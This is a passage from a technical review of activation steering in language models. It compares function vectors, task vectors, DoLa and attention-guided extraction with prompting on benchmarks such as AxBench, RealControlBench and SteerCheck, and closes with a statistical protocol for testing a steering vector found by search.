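Behaviours that were easier to steer in one of Tan and colleagues' two models were usually easier to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the behaviour and its examples matter more than the model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found much less consistency in *Steering off Course*, which tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. They rebuilt the steering for each model, so they tested whether a method transfers between models, not whether a finished vector does.

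Two of the methods replace the examples in a prompt with an activation edit. After examples such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a model responds to a new word with its opposite. A task vector is the activation that such a prompt produces at one layer, and it overwrites the activation for a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the program adds it to the activation. The 11 tasks included opposites, capital cities and translation. The table shows how many model-task combinations reached a given share of the accuracy the same model had with five examples in its prompt.

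| Method | Half of that accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The scores in the last two rows are probably too high, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the best score over all settings and do not describe testing the best settings separately.

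The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. Its inventors had tested it only on the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, DoLa raised the main accuracy measure for two of ten models, lowered it for three and left it unchanged for five. DoLa relies on facts emerging gradually over the layers, but in many of the models the right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural feature that predicted success but found none.

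### Changing how the vector is extracted

Searching for better settings raised the success rate of function vectors at the 90% level from 20% to 52%, so a failure with default settings is poor evidence that steering can't work. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) found the same for the way the vector is extracted, using 512 concepts covering fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places someone might love.

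Each concept had 400 prompts about general statements, half of which began with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage. An algorithm then learned a direction at each layer that distinguishes the two halves. Earlier work had taken the activations from one fixed token near the end of the prompt. Using a different one of the last few tokens raised the success rate for fears from 10% to 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to 73%.

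Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token separately at each layer, taking the one that pays the most attention to the added instruction. They also replace the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention. An instruction to be afraid of snakes affects an answer about one's greatest fear far more than an answer about the colour of the sky, and the new labels can reflect this. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

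| Extraction | Fears | Expertise | Moods | All five classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed token | 10.3% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Token chosen by attention | 72.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |
| Token and labels from attention | 91.5% | 96.5% | 96.9% | 94.8% |

Choosing the token by attention also raised the score of a plain difference of averages, from 42% to 74%. The final edit still adds one fixed vector per layer, so these concepts already had usable directions. A vector can therefore fail because the extraction missed a direction that exists, which weakens Braun's explanation, at least as a general one.

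The 95% figure is generous, however, because each of the five questions per concept counted as a success if GPT-4o accepted the answer at any of ten strengths. If each strength worked independently 26% of the time, at least one of the ten would work 95% of the time. Trying ten strengths doesn't explain the gain from the new labels, since the yes-or-no labels averaged only 78% with the same ten. But someone using the vector has to pick one strength in advance, and taking the best result for each question hides the variation between inputs that Tan and colleagues measured.

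How well the recipe works also depends on the model, as Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attention labels lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as much data, the attention labels reached 84.3%, about one point above the ordinary labels.

### Comparisons with prompting

Even a reliable vector is of limited use if asking for the concept in the prompt works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting on 500 concepts for each of four settings, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples used to build the vectors in most methods, and a language model also wrote the steering prompt.

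Every activation method then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to score it. The overall score was the harmonic mean of a judge's three ratings, each from 0 to 2:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5.

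| Method | 2B model, layer 10 | 9B model, layer 20 | Average of four settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit of activations | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to weights | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
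| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to make the examples probable | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Prompting had the highest average by a clear margin, although two trained activation edits matched or came close to it on the smaller model. The classifier's direction detected concepts about as well as any method did, with a score of 0.94 where guessing gives 0.5, but it was nearly the worst at producing them. Good separation therefore doesn't make a direction good for steering, although it may predict which behaviours are steerable, as Braun found.

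By late 2026, some methods that adapt the push to each token had caught up with prompting on this benchmark. The flow-based method of Jin and colleagues is one example. *Steer Like the LLM* starts from the observation that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. It imitates this with the edit

h' = h + α max(0, w · h + b) v

where training sets w, b and v so that the edited model behaves as it would with the prompt. The training can leave out answers where the prompt itself failed. The paper reports that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering toward personas.

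Simpler vectors, such as the corrected ones of Xenos and colleagues, still score lower. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show that AxBench had understated the performance of sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them to the tags people give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then kept only the best matches and dropped features with little effect on the output. The selected features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Because of this selection, the result holds for concepts that an autoencoder captures well. The three papers and AxBench use different concepts, judges or both, so their scores can't be combined into a single ranking.

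*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that many of the benchmark's concepts are very narrow and that its instructions are a random sample, not chosen to test a given concept. A method with a high average score may also produce some damaged text. When Xenos and colleagues required minimum ratings for fluency and instruction following, scores dropped sharply once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, and the methods with the strongest steering lost most. At a minimum of 1.7, there was no concept on which every method qualified.

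### Is the effect specific to the vector?

A vector built for honesty may raise an honesty score just because any disturbance of the model raises it. The usual control is a set of random vectors of the same length, but vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scales each vector until it produces the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, about 0.14 bits.

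One test used a vector from contrastive activation addition that was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Over 128 questions, the vector raised the wanted answer's logit relative to the other answer's by 4.23 on average. It was compared with 320 control vectors of each of three kinds.

| Control vectors | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
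| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Training pairs, each reversed with a chance of one half | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector had an effect of 4.23, clearly larger than that of random directions. But random directions still averaged 1.12, about a quarter as much, so a researcher without this control would attribute the whole effect to the concept.

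The control vectors were made by reversing half of the training pairs, which should remove the concept and keep everything else. However, a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, a problem that Luo and colleagues call alignment leakage. The real vector failed the comparison under the rule fixed in advance (p = 0.016, with a limit of 0.01), but the four controls that did better all had cosines above 0.8 with it, so the comparison was partly with near-copies of the vector itself.

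Control directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. This is encouraging for a search, which needn't find the exact direction. However, these partly aligned directions came from the structured controls. The purely random directions almost all had cosines within 0.03 of zero.

The vector moved some answers in the wrong direction here too, on a much newer model than Tan and colleagues used. The shift was 1.5 logits or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. Luo and colleagues' test is strict, but a vector for switching from English to French passed all of it on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

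### Side effects and control over intensity

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only through fluency and instruction following. Luo and colleagues tested for a subtler side effect, in which a model becomes less sycophantic by simply contradicting the user instead of weighing the facts. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user is right.

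In multiple-choice tests of two models, each scored in two ways, the vector improved the results in all four cases when the user was wrong, but worsened them in three when the user was right. Testing only with mistaken users would have made all four cases look like successes.

Three people then rated free-text answers to the same prompts. In DeepSeek's answers, the share with the correct fact rose by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. For Qwen the changes were 2 points and 0, even though the only case that had passed the multiple-choice test was Qwen's. Luo and colleagues could not rely on an automatic judge because it agreed too poorly with the human raters.

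Cai and colleagues compared steering with prompting on a wider range of tasks in RealControlBench, using three open models. One part tests five formatting rules that a program can check, including the fixed closing sentence that no activation method produced. The models followed the rules 90 to 96% of the time when prompted, and 28 to 39% of the time when steered with the best activation method for each model. Prompting has an advantage here because such rules can be stated exactly in a sentence.

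Activation steering and prompting produced closer results when the task called for a judgement. In one test, a model had to call a tool, ask for missing information, or recognise that no suitable tool was available. Qwen3-8B made the right decision 42.0% of the time with the best activation method and 40.5% with prompting. But once the model received the missing information or tool, it completed the task in 16.3% of cases with that activation method and 24.5% with prompting.

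Gains in mathematics were small and didn't transfer consistently. On 280 held-out problems from the set used to derive the vectors, each model solved two to nine more problems with its best activation method than without steering. The method that gave Llama-3.1-8B its largest gain on these problems lowered its score on a harder competition by only one problem out of 30.

Another part of the benchmark tries to shorten the models' reasoning without losing correct answers. The table compares a prompt with contrastive activation addition.

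| Model | Accuracy, no steering | Prompt: length / accuracy | Vector: length / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | −41.5% / 77.0% | −3.2% / 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6% | −29.6% / 47.2% | −19.3% / 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.4% | −38.4% / 43.8% | −1.0% / 48.4% |

On Llama, the vector shortened the reasoning less than the prompt did, and it lowered accuracy by 20 points, while the prompt lowered it by 3. The vector had little effect on the other two models.

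This test aimed to shorten the reasoning as much as possible, so it doesn't measure whether steering can achieve a chosen reduction, such as 20%. The spread from 1% to 19% for one recipe suggests that steering can't do this without calibration on each model. The controller of Skifstad and colleagues has a similar limit, since the effect of a given setting depends on the concept. To get weddings into half of a model's stories, one would have to measure how often that model writes about weddings at different steering strengths, then check the chosen strength on new prompts.

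### Testing an intervention found by search

Suppose a search finds a vector, layer and strength that seem to make a model write about weddings. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. **Fix everything before the test.** That includes the strength, the sampling temperature and the definition of success. The test prompts must be ones the search never used, or selection error will inflate the score. Some should have a different system message or format, since this is where Tan and colleagues saw vectors weaken.
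2. **Generate whole texts with and without the vector on the same prompts.** Report how many prompts improved and how many got worse, as well as the average. Reversing the vector's sign is a useful extra check, and it should make weddings rarer.
3. **Repeat the test with random vectors of equal size.** Size here should mean KL divergence on unrelated prompts, or at least length. If b of N random vectors do as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1) / (N + 1), so it takes 99 random vectors, none of them as good, to reach 0.01.
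4. **Ask for weddings in the prompt.** The same judge should score these texts. If the prompt does better and the user is free to change it, there is little practical reason to steer.
5. **Judge each text for the concept, the instruction and fluency.** A text should count as a success only if it passes on all three. People should rate a sample as well, to find out how far to trust the judge.
6. **Test a task that has nothing to do with weddings.** A set of arithmetic problems would show whether the vector damages other abilities, and ordinary questions would show whether weddings turn up where they don't belong.

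The number of texts limits what such a test can establish. If n independent texts contain no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a steering vector succeeds on all 30 texts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. This limit falls to 1% with 300 texts and 0.1% with 3,000. Comparing two methods takes even more data. If steering and prompting each succeed about half the time, 300 texts per method can reliably separate them only when their success rates differ by more than about 8 percentage points.

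These figures assume that every text comes from a different prompt. Ten texts from each of 30 prompts give much less information than 300 texts from different prompts, because a vector that fails on one prompt will probably fail on it again. If the correlation between texts from the same prompt is 0.5, the 300 texts carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate could plausibly be about 5%. Because steerability varies so much between prompts, testing more prompts is a better use of computation than generating more texts from the same ones.
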